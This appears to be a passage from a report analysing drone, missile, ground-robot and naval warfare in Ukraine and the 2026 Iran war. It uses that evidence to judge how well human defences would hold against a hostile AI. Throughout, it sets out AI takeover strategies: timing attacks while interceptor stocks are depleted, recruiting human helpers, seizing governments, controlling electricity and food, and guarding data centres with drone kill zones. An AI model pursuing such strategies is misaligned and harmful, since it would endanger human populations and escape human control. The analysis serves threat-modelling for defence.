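Russia now fits jet engines to many of its Shaheds, the long-range attack drones it copied from Iran. In late November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered Shaheds and stopped 91 percent of Russia's other drones, according to General Staff figures reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jet-powered Shaheds got through, compared with roughly 70 of the other drones.

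Crews with enough time can also save ammunition by firing one interceptor and launching another only if the first misses. If they don't have time to wait for the result, they have to fire two at once.

### Interceptors

Suppose a defence has 300 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of a hit, and fires two at every incoming weapon. A weapon gets through only if both miss, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2²). Against 100 weapons, the defence uses 200 interceptors and about 4 weapons get through. Against 500, it has enough interceptors to fire at only 150. About 6 of those get through, along with the other 350, for a total of about 356, which is 89 times as many as in the smaller attack.

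Firing interceptors one at a time avoids wasting them on targets that others have already destroyed. But 300 interceptors that hit 80 percent of the time can destroy only about 240 of 500 weapons, leaving about 260.

Cheap interceptors help much more. If the defenders add 1,000 interceptor drones, each with a 60 percent chance of a hit, and send two at each of the 500 weapons, about 80 weapons survive. The defenders can then fire two of their original 300 interceptors at each of these, and only about 3 get through.

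| Attack | Defence | Weapons that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weapons | 300 interceptors, two per target | 4 |
| 500 weapons | 300 interceptors, two per target | 356 |
| 500 weapons | 300 interceptors, one at a time | 260 |
| 500 weapons | the same 300, two per target, after 1,000 interceptor drones | 3 |

At $4,000 each, the 1,000 interceptor drones would cost $4 million, about the price of one Patriot missile. However, they would be far too slow to stop ballistic missiles, and all of them would have to be within range of the attack.

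### Money

A Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million, according to CSIS figures quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026). Cicurel puts the price of a Shahed drone at $50,000 to $70,000. Firing two Patriots at a Shahed therefore costs more than 100 times as much as the drone. US forces rarely did this in the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, though Gulf states may have done so in the first days. Aircraft did fire air-to-air missiles at drones, and some of those missiles cost $1 million each.

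Interceptor drones, by contrast, cost the defender less than the attacker spends: at $4,000 each and a 60 percent success rate, they cost about $6,700 for every Shahed destroyed, roughly a tenth of what the attacker paid for it. Against these defences, an AI that relied on cheap drones to bankrupt its opponents would run out of money first, unless it could make the drones much more cheaply.

An expensive interceptor can also be worth firing at a cheap weapon if it protects something valuable. A Pentagon assessment put the damage from one Iranian strike on a US naval headquarters in Bahrain at about $200 million, far more than two Patriot interceptors would have cost. Rich countries can afford many such interceptions, and they tend to run out of missiles before money.

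### Israel, Ukraine and the Russian bomber bases

Conditions favoured the defenders when Iran attacked Israel in April 2024. Israel's military said that Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, and that Israel and its partners stopped 99 percent of them. A few ballistic missiles hit an Israeli air base. The drones took hours to arrive, and Jordan shot some down on the way. US warships fired between four and seven SM-3 interceptors, their first use in combat. The attack lasted one night, so it showed little about how long the defenders could have kept this up.

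Ukraine has had to defend itself almost every night. Before September 2024, Russia launched about 130 Shahed drones a week, and within six months it was launching as many as 1,100, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* counts about 56,700 Russian air attacks in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024. Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in October, so the share getting through rose tenfold, from 2 to 20 percent.

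Numbers explain only part of the fall. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* also cites better guidance, more resistance to jamming, and Russia's growing knowledge of where the defences were. Russia also added decoys, which made up about 40 percent of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones counted in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

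Ukraine's defences then improved. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted over 90% of drones in March* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 90 percent of 6,463 drones that month. On 24 March, Russia launched nearly 1,000 drones, a one-day record at the time, but did not saturate the defence, which stopped 94.6 percent of the incoming weapons. In Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, credited the improvement to short-range defences and interceptor drones.

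Nearly all of these figures originally come from the Ukrainian Air Force, which has reasons to want to look effective. Kyiv Dialogue's totals are within 2 percent of those from CSIS, but both use Air Force data, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

An attacker can sometimes avoid layered air defences by launching weapons from inside the country. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked several airfields deep inside Russia with small drones launched from close range. Ukraine's security service said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. Even the lower figure is a serious loss, since the aircraft included bombers that Russia no longer makes. Air defences along a border give little protection against weapons already inside the country, and an AI with human helpers could have weapons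 inside many countries. Bases would need their own short-range defences and shelters for their aircraft.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026. By late March, according to Cicurel, Iran had fired about 3,770 drones, 1,560 ballistic missiles and 28 cruise missiles at targets in over a dozen countries. The defenders had intercepted more than 90 percent of these weapons, but more than 180 drones and 90 ballistic missiles had hit their targets, about one in 20 of each type.

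The UAE took the most fire. Its defence ministry said it had stopped 1,342 of 1,422 drones (94 percent) by 8 March, as Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) reported. After 9 March, the ministry published only the number of weapons it detected. Park reports in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the United States had not independently verified the Gulf states' interception rates, though they match what Ukraine achieves when it has enough interceptors.

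The defences had a lot of help, because Iran spread its fire over many countries and American and Israeli aircraft destroyed its launchers. Iran fired over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day but fewer than 30 a day in the second week. The interceptors mainly had to last until the bombing worked. Against an AI, they would have to last until people found whatever was launching the weapons, which could take much longer. Drone launchers are harder to find, because Iranian crews can launch a Shahed from a pickup truck and drive away.

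The share of ballistic missiles fired at Israel that hit populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks of the war to about 27 percent between 13 and 22 March. By then, many of the missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs, and Israel let some of them fall to save interceptors.

The United States also used its own interceptors quickly. CSIS estimates that it had 2,330 Patriots before the war and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in 39 days, or 27 to 37 a day. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 a year, fewer than two a day, and about half of those go to allies. CSIS estimates that by late July, after more fighting, 759 to 827 Patriots were left and THAAD stocks had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). CNN reported that the war had used nearly 80 percent of THAAD interceptors, a much higher share than CSIS estimated (Israel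 National News, *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks*, 2026). The Pentagon has confirmed neither figure, but an American official told ABC News that the CSIS numbers roughly reflect actual use (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026).

Restoring both stocks will take three years or more, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are "no good alternatives" for stopping ballistic missiles.

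Ukraine depends on the same missiles. It intercepted an average of 37 percent of ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 percent in April, a fall that the Konrad Adenauer Foundation links to the war with Iran. From September to November, Ukraine's Air Force counted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles intercepted. The research group Frontline Data Lab estimated that Russia had launched 331, which makes the success rate 8 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The Pentagon was delaying about 60 Patriot interceptors at the time, so both politics and production contributed to the shortage.

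The world's armies draw on a few small stocks of advanced interceptors, so a war in one region uses up interceptors that another would need. This is a serious problem if those armies have to stop a hostile AI together. The AI could wait for humans to fight each other, then attack in the years before factories replaced the interceptors. It would need ballistic missiles to exploit this shortage, though, and these are much harder to build in secret than drones.

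### Interceptor drones, lasers, microwaves and jamming

Interceptor drones have the best combat record of the newer defences. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that they usually cost $2,000 to $4,000, and cites Ukrainian officials who say that the country made over 100,000 in 2025 and that more than 60 percent succeed in combat. President Zelensky gives an average success rate of 68 percent in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, estimates 60 to 90 percent against ordinary Shaheds. These estimates all come from people with an interest in the drones' success. But the United States sent 10,000 interceptor drones of another type, Merops, to the Middle East, which suggests that it finds the idea convincing. Jet-powered Shaheds are harder to hit, and interceptors will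 have to get faster to stop them.

A laser uses electricity instead of ammunition. Britain's defence ministry said in November 2025 that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour in trials, for about £10 a shot. Israel's defence ministry said earlier that year that soldiers had shot down dozens of enemy drones with prototype lasers. Lasers therefore solve most of the cost and ammunition problems, but they still need time to destroy each drone, because the beam has to stay on it until it burns through a vital part. If that takes five seconds and the drones are in range for a minute, one laser can destroy at most 12. Fog, rain and smoke also weaken the beam.

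High-power microwaves damage electronics and can disable many drones at once, so they counter saturation attacks more directly. Epirus, an American manufacturer, said that a single pulse from its Leonidas weapon brought down 49 small drones at a demonstration in August 2025, but a demonstration against targets the maker chose is much weaker evidence than combat. Microwave weapons also have short ranges. A British one that brought down more than 100 drones in trials reaches only about a kilometre, which could be enough to protect a power station but not a city.

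Jamming is cheap and doesn't use up interceptors. According to Kyiv Dialogue, Ukraine's Lima system sends false coordinates to Russian Kinzhal missiles, and some have crashed up to 200 kilometres from their targets. If jamming diverted 30 percent of the 500 weapons in the saturation example, the defence would face 350, and 206 would get through instead of 356.

Onboard autonomy removes much of this benefit, because a drone that navigates by camera and recognises its own target may need neither a pilot's commands nor satellite navigation. The defenders then have to destroy it physically, so they need interceptors for the 150 weapons that jamming would have diverted. Iran has also used drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which are immune to jamming even with a human pilot.

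But autonomy helps interceptor drones in the same way. CSIS notes that onboard AI lets them recognise targets and navigate despite jamming, and could let groups of them divide up incoming weapons. An army's defences would be much harder to overwhelm if it could launch 1,000 interceptors without 1,000 pilots. An AI could also use the same defences to protect its own data centres.

### Offensive-then-defensive scaling

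If AI makes drones cheap for everyone, both sides might have far more of them. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that growing numbers often help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern it calls "offensive-then-defensive scaling". In its main example, two small armies face each other across a long border. If both armies grow, the attacker can send more soldiers through the places the defender has left weakly guarded. If they keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to guard the whole border well. The paper suggests that drone swarms could follow the same pattern.

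In a simple model of air defence, the defender divides its interceptors equally among 50 power stations. Each interceptor stops one drone. The attacker chooses where to strike, but no more than 20 drones can attack a station at once without getting in each other's way. The defender always has five times as many interceptors as the attacker has drones.

| Drones | Interceptors | Interceptors at each station | Drones that get through |
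|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 150 | 750 | 15 | 35 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

The attacker does better and then worse as both forces grow, even though the ratio between them stays the same. With 100 drones, it can send 20 to each of five stations and get ten past the defenders at each one. With 200, it faces 20 interceptors at any station it attacks.

The turning point exists only because of the limit of 20. If thousands of drones could attack a station together, the defender would need thousands of interceptors at every station to close the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* found the pattern in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, so applying it to air defence is only a plausible extension. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* objects more broadly that technologies have no fixed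 tendency to help attackers or defenders, and that strategy and politics matter more.

A more capable attacker would move the turning point further away. Suppose its drones dodged so well that each took three interceptors to stop. With 200 drones and 1,000 interceptors, about 133 drones would now get through instead of none, and the defender would need 3,000 interceptors to stop them all again. At $4,000 each, the 2,000 extra interceptors would add only $8 million to the bill.

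Timing could be a bigger problem. An AI good at strategy would try to attack while adding more weapons still favoured the attacker, before the defender had filled the gaps in its defences. It might also invent a new kind of weapon to which this reasoning doesn't apply. Garfinkel and Dafoe limit their argument to larger quantities of existing weapons because new kinds are hard to predict. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders.

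### What attacks by people can show about an AI

People planned every attack described here, and no army has fought an air campaign planned by something more intelligent than its own officers. The evidence about physical limits should still apply, because a Shahed would fly no faster if an AI chose its target, and a factory that makes two interceptors a day would still make two. For an AI using existing weapons, the costs, flight times and production rates are probably the most useful figures in this record.

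Interception rates are a much less reliable guide, because they depend on how well the attacker plans. Human planners using ordinary tools increased the share of Russia's drones that got through tenfold in eight months. An AI might find the same improvements in days. It might also avoid Iran's mistake of spreading its fire. If the defence with 300 interceptors and 1,000 interceptor drones had to divide them equally among five cities, and the attacker aimed all 500 weapons at one city, about 387 would get through instead of 3.

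There is also no evidence about much larger attacks. Russia launched about 1,000 drones on its record day in March 2026, and Ukraine stopped 94.6 percent of them. An AI that stockpiled a few months of a large factory's output could send tens of thousands, and Ukraine's success rate doesn't show how many drones would have overwhelmed its defences. No attacker on this scale has also controlled some of the defender's radars and interceptors, which would be a far greater advantage than better drones.

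The war in Ukraine also shows how much damage a country can absorb, which is some evidence in the defenders' favour. Kyiv Dialogue reported in late 2025 that Ukraine had lost about 70 percent of its electricity generating capacity since 2022. A year later, its government still ran the country and its army was still fighting. Drones and missiles can wreck power stations and kill many people, but an AI would still need forces on the ground to control territory.

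## Ground and sea defences against uncrewed forces

In Ukraine, drones have made it extremely dangerous to advance over open ground or to sail a warship near a hostile coast. This danger to attackers would help people defend a country against an AI's machines, but it would also help an AI that already held some territory keep human armies out.

### The kill zone in Ukraine

Drones spot and attack almost anything that moves in a *kill zone* on both sides of the front line in Ukraine. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes a band 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) wide along a front of more than 700 miles. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, gives a width of 20 to 30 kilometres, and an article from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University gives 20 to 50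 kilometres.

Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80 percent by 2025. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and inflict over 80 percent of enemy casualties. On those figures, the average member of a drone unit causes 16 times as many casualties as the average soldier in other units. But drone units aren't solely responsible for these casualties, because drones often kill soldiers whom infantry, mines or artillery have already stopped in the open.

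Both armies now survive mainly by spreading out and hiding. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine’s Kill Zone* describes teams of two or three soldiers in tiny dugouts. They call in drones instead of shooting, because shooting would reveal where they are. According to the Hoover article, a square kilometre of active front may have only 10 to 30 infantry on the line. Russia has largely given up big formations and now attacks with a handful of soldiers at a time.

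Supplying these soldiers is dangerous too. Ukrainian troops hang nets over supply roads, and LBC, a British broadcaster, reported seeing vehicles with jammers, cages and welded plates moving slowly towards the front. A CNN team that planned to walk for an hour each way along a supposedly safer stretch of road was out for five hours and faced at least 14 attacks or close encounters with drones.

Jamming can still be very effective against weapons that rely on satellite navigation. Kostiuk and colleagues report that it cut the accuracy of Excalibur artillery shells from 70 percent to 6 percent during Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Jamming can't affect drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, so armies have to stop them with nets, guns or other drones. These drones are heavier and slower than radio-controlled ones, but they usually reach 10 to 25 kilometres.

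Myre writes that the front in Ukraine has barely moved in four years. Zagorodnyuk thinks the new weapons favour defence, at least for now, because attackers have to expose themselves. Fearon's reasoning is much the same. If they are right, an AI trying to conquer a well-armed country with ground forces would face the same problem as Russia.

### What ground robots can do

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). That is about 1,000 a day, and the monthly total doubled roughly every four and a half months. Units earn points for each successful mission that they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to log as many as possible. The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs.

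Ground robots carry supplies well enough for some units to depend on them. A colonel quoted by Australia's Lowy Institute said they handle 70 percent of one brigade's front-line supply. They also evacuate the wounded. Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026) describes a robot that carried a wounded soldier 36.5 kilometres in about two hours and 13 minutes. It came under fire and ran over two anti-personnel mines, but the soldier suffered no further injuries.

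In summer 2025, a single robot armed with a heavy machine gun held an intersection for 45 days against repeated Russian attacks. A soldier operated it remotely, using information from drones that watched the area continuously. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the robot's cost at $10,000 to $30,000.

Assaults by uncrewed forces have had mixed results. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout with aerial drones and robots carrying explosives, and the surviving defenders surrendered when another robot approached. The brigade said no Ukrainian infantry took part (Defense One, *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t*, 2026). The unit's commander called it the first capture of its kind, a claim that CNN found hard to corroborate. When President Zelensky celebrated a similar capture in April 2026, experts told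 The Moscow Times that the announcement was mainly public relations (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

A much larger attack followed near Lyman in autumn 2026. Russian Telegram channels reported that Russian forces repelled 28 armed Ukrainian robots: 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight meant to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones defeated the attack but thinks the defeat matters little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

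Robots have had more success alongside infantry. In Operation Vivaldi, they broke into Russian positions and cleared the way for soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) credits the operation with freeing dozens of square miles.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that robots will support infantry rather than replace them for the foreseeable future. Most have wheels or tracks and can't climb, jump or wade as people can. Most also need a constant link to an operator, which jamming, hills or a cut cable can break. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told reporters that ground robots need more attention than aerial drones because it is hard for them to drive themselves reliably across a battlefield.

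An AI would find some of these problems easier than Ukraine does, because it could copy a pilot program for every robot. It would still need either a working radio link or a capable computer on each robot, which adds to the cost. Better piloting also wouldn't enable a wheeled robot to climb stairs.

### Why taking and holding ground has needed people

Stopping an enemy from crossing a field is much easier than controlling a town. An occupying force has to search buildings, guard prisoners, run checkpoints, and tell resistance fighters from civilians. Even in the July 2025 attack, the robots and drones only led the prisoners back to Ukrainian lines, where people took charge of them.

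Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants when the population is hostile. A country of 40 million people would need 800,000, and the whole world about 160 million. The Hoover article puts the price of a typical Ukrainian ground robot at $24,000. If one robot could do the work of one soldier, enough robots for the country would cost about $19 billion, less than many governments spend on defence each year. Money might therefore be a smaller obstacle than the AI's need for robots that can do a soldier's whole job, which nobody yet makes, and for factories to build and repair hundreds of thousands of them.

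Without soldiers or such robots, an AI could recruit people to police others, as occupying armies have often done. It might take over a government and use its police. It could also leave most of the country unoccupied and control what people need, such as electricity and food deliveries, while threatening to bomb anyone who resisted. This would take fewer resources than occupation, but the AI would find it harder to stop people from organising, hiding weapons or sabotaging its supplies, and insurgents have outlasted much stronger armies.

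However, an AI might not need to hold much ground. Its data centres, power stations and factories could fit into a few industrial areas. A kill zone 20 kilometres deep around one of them would cover about 1,260 square kilometres, and human troops would have to cross it under surveillance. The advantage that drones give defenders would then work against humanity. Armies would probably have to attack the site with missiles or cut off its supplies.

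Holding a front line is also getting easier for machines. If infantry mostly sit in dugouts and watch for targets, cameras and microphones could do much of that work. According to the Lowy Institute, Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi has predicted that units using robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually 80 percent fewer. His forecast may be optimistic, since he is promoting the methods of his own corps, which includes the brigade behind the July 2025 attack.

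### Whether drones have revolutionised war

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in the 2004 book *Military Power* that how armies use their forces matters more than the technology they have. Since the First World War, good armies have survived very heavy fire by using cover, spreading out, and combining infantry, armour and artillery so that each protects the others. Armies that did this badly suffered terrible losses, and new weapons mostly made those losses worse. On this view, drones give armies another strong reason to use these methods.

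Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones are vulnerable to air defences, require costly equipment and trained operators, and can't hit what an enemy has hidden. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones alone didn't produce the revolutionary effects that others had attributed to them. They were mainly concerned with large drones that fly for many hours at medium altitude, as their companion article *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022) shows.

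Their argument about cost doesn't apply well to the small drones that now dominate the front. Ukraine makes millions of these drones each year and can afford to lose most of them, though it still has to train their operators. The argument about hiding has held up much better, because soldiers who stay in a dugout live longer than those who drive to the front in a tank.

Other sceptics accept that drones are deadly in Ukraine but think the conditions there are unusual. The air-power analyst Justin Bronk points out in Foreign Affairs that neither side controls the air and that both lost many of their best armoured units early in the war. On this account, small drones work so well because neither army can manoeuvre. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) compares this argument to the claim that medieval cavalry dominated because the infantry was bad.

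Zagorodnyuk replies that an air force can now keep enemy jets away and still fail to stop thousands of enemy drones from flying a few hundred metres above friendly troops. The 2026 war with Iran partly supports him, since Iranian drones hit bases despite American air superiority. But no large army advanced through a kill zone in that war, so it didn't test whether tanks with strong air support could get across one.

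Amos Fox, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, argues that drones are strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they can't take or hold territory, seal borders or protect people. "Irrelevant" is too strong for weapons that cause most of the casualties and have kept a larger army from advancing, but he is mostly right about territory. The best evidence against him on that point is limited to one intersection, one dugout and an operation in which infantry followed the robots. That operation also fits Biddle's view fairly well, because it combined several kinds of force, some of them uncrewed.

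In a war with an AI, whether the change lasts matters more than whether it counts as a revolution. Zagorodnyuk expects autonomy to strengthen the change but calls fully autonomous weapons immature. An AI that found a way to move ground forces under constant drone attack would remove defenders' current advantage.

### How Ukraine pushed back the Black Sea Fleet

At sea, the weaker side has done better with uncrewed weapons than anyone has on land. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it has disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet with missiles, aerial drones and uncrewed boats packed with explosives, Kostiuk and colleagues report. Missiles sank the cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022, and uncrewed boats sank the corvette *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Caesar Kunikov* in February 2024.

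The boats first attacked alone or in small raids. By 2025, Ukraine could control several groups of dozens of boats at once, each with a different job, and some carried missiles that threatened the helicopters and jets Russia sent to hunt them. Russia moved its most important ships from Crimea to Novorossiysk, on the eastern side of the Black Sea. Its ships are now at risk within roughly 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of Crimea. Ukraine has reopened a route for grain exports.

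Russia protected its harbours with floating barriers, nets, guns and patrol boats. These defences struggled against attacks that combined uncrewed boats with drones and missiles, but they have improved, and Kostiuk and colleagues call Novorossiysk a challenging target. A narrow harbour entrance lets defenders put their barriers and guns where the boats have to pass, but it gives less protection against underwater attacks. In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said it had damaged a submarine at Novorossiysk with an underwater drone. Russia denied the claim.

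Ukraine hasn't taken control of the Black Sea, which Kostiuk and colleagues think would require conventional warships as well. Ukraine also had some unusual advantages. The sea is small, and Turkey closed the straits to warships in 2022, so Russia couldn't easily replace its losses from other fleets.

Ukraine's uncrewed boats depend heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by an American company. An AI that copied Ukraine's methods could have a serious weakness here, because people can deny an enemy such a link. In February 2026, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones. But water has fewer obstacles than a battlefield on land, and an AI could probably put enough software on each boat for it to travel much of the way without a link.

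### Submarines, mines and the open ocean

A warship is much harder to find in the open ocean than in the Black Sea. The Pacific is more than 350 times as large, and a camera on a small boat, two metres above the water, can see the surface only about five kilometres away. A ship that travels at 37 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of nearly 39,000 square kilometres, almost the size of Switzerland, three hours after it was last located. Small boats also lack the fuel to search for weeks and have trouble in storms. An AI would need satellites, aircraft or larger vessels to threaten fleets far from land, and these cost more and take longer to build than small boats.

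Submarines avoid most of the weapons that drove Russia's ships from Crimea. Explosive boats stay on the surface, and underwater drones are harder for a pilot to steer because ordinary radio signals travel only a short distance through seawater. Underwater drones therefore have to make most of their own decisions, which would suit an AI better than a human navy, though they would still have to find the submarine.

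Mines also work without a radio link. In 1950, about 3,000 mines off the North Korean port of Wonsan delayed a landing force of some 250 ships for days, although North Korea had hardly any navy. Mines would probably sink an AI's cargo ships as well as anyone else's. However, minefields work partly because captains won't risk their crews. An AI could send cheap uncrewed vessels ahead of its valuable ones and accept the losses.

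### Ports and undersea cables

More than 80 percent of world trade by volume travels by sea, so closing a few large ports could quickly disrupt a country's fuel, food and weapons production. Ports can't be hidden or moved, and their cranes take months or years to replace. But an AI would need ports too. If its factories relied on motors from China, it couldn't close Chinese ports without stopping its own production, unless it already had a large stockpile.

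Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. The network has over 500 cables totalling about 1.5 million kilometres, and most are no thicker than a garden hose for much of their length. Guarding them with one patrol boat for every 100 kilometres would take 15,000 boats, so countries rely on spare routes and quick repairs instead. Cables already suffer 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from anchors and fishing gear, usually with little effect on users because traffic moves to other cables.

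Cutting several undersea cables at once is more serious than cutting one. On Christmas Day 2024, a power cable and four data cables failed in the Gulf of Finland, and Finnish authorities suspected that a tanker had dragged its anchor across them. Finland coped because it had other connections. Tonga had only one international data cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in 2022, and repairs took about five weeks. The world has only a few dozen cable repair ships, so an attacker that damaged 100 cables in a week could cause outages lasting many months. An AI with copies on several continents would also lose its own best connections, so it would have some reason to leave the cables alone until it no longer needed them.

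### Which defences depend on a human attacker

Some of these defences work partly because human attackers are afraid of dying and take years to replace. Others work only while the attacker has few machines.

| Defence | Does it need a human attacker? | Does it need an attacker short of machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire that forces attackers to take cover | Yes, because a robot has no fear | No |
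| Casualties that turn the public against a war | Yes | No |
| Jamming | Usually, because it breaks the link to a remote pilot | No |
| Minefields | Partly, because people hesitate to enter them | Yes |
| Drone kill zones | No | Yes |
| Harbour nets and barriers | No | Yes |
| Ditches, rubble and stairs | No, and they stop most robots better than people | Partly |

Minefields are the clearest example of a defence that relies partly on attackers being unwilling to lose soldiers. If a path has 50 mines and each destroys one robot, an AI can clear it by losing 50 robots, which would cost $1.2 million at Ukrainian prices. Few human commanders would send 50 soldiers to their deaths to clear it. Anti-personnel mines may not even stop the robots, as the Ukrainian evacuation showed.

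Kill zones should hold up better, because small drones cost much less than the robots they destroy. Kostiuk and colleagues report that many ground robots can survive several drone strikes. If it takes five drones at $500 each to destroy a $24,000 robot, the defender spends about a tenth as much as the attacker. But the defender needs enough drones within range. Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day along the whole front, according to the Hoover article. If 900 of them could reach one sector, they would stop 180 robots there, and an AI that sent 1,000 would get most of them through.

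Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026). The General Staff's count is only 3,213 since 2022, so the larger number may include robots that were damaged but not destroyed. Ukraine also says these losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. An AI without soldiers couldn't do that, and its front-line machines would run out of ammunition and charged batteries unless it replaced its supply robots as fast as defenders destroyed them.

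## Sensing, hiding and speed of coordination

Soldiers at the front in Ukraine live longest when drones can't find them. An AI that could see into every dugout would remove much of that protection, and people with the same ability could find the AI's workshops and server halls. Military leaders have expected for decades that somebody would acquire this ability. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth.

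In the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist of RAND argues that however powerful computers become, nobody can count on them to clear away the confusion of war. Lin (2025), in a review of the same name, links the hope of clearing it away to the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. In the 2026 war, by contrast, Iran was still launching ballistic missiles after three weeks of American and Israeli bombing.

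### How sensor fusion works

Every sensor misses something. A radar measures distance well but may not distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry. A camera usually can in clear weather, but a single picture gives only a rough idea of distance. A radio receiver detects a launcher only while its crew is transmitting. Sensor fusion combines their reports, and the result can be better than the best of them. If one sensor locates an object with a typical error of 100 metres and another with a typical error of 50, the best combination of the two has an error of

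1/√(1/100² + 1/50²) ≈ 45 metres.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and that both sensors measured the same object. The second assumption can be hard to ensure. Suppose a radar and a camera each report 20 vehicles in a valley. The software has to match each radar echo with the right picture, and there are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) ways to pair them. If it matches a lorry's echo with a launcher's picture, it puts the launcher where the lorry is. It has to repeat the matching a few seconds later, when the vehicles have moved and some are under trees.

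With two sets of reports, a well-known method finds the best match quickly. If a radio receiver adds a third set of 20 reports, the number of combinations rises to about 6 × 10³⁶, and a computer that checked a billion billion every second would need about 190 billion years to check them all. Good software skips most combinations, since a vehicle can't be in two places 5 kilometres apart at once. But matching three or more sets of reports is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

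### Geist's case against total awareness

Geist points out that sensor data can be wrong, and that more data won't help an analyst who doesn't know which of it to ignore. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre described VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that estimated the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents partly on how many reports they sent, so they sent many, and much of what the system analysed was worthless.

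Data can also be missing. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that the United States flew no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days before the missile crisis of 1962. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union hadn't put offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks an AI trained on past data would tend to make the same mistake. A much cleverer analyst might have thought the missiles more likely, but would still have had no photographs showing where they were.

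Geist's other main point is that the work of interpreting sensor data can grow faster than the available computing power. An extra sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, but it also adds to the work of finding the true one. A plan to strike mobile launchers is useless if the computer finishes it after they have driven away.

Software also has to make assumptions to interpret data. In *The Algorithmic Fog of War*, Rondeaux imagines a Ukrainian artillery commander with two targeting systems that receive the same data, including more than 600,000 reports of enemy positions a month. The systems recommend different targets because different companies built them at different times. The commander has a few minutes to choose, and neither system shows how it reached its recommendation.

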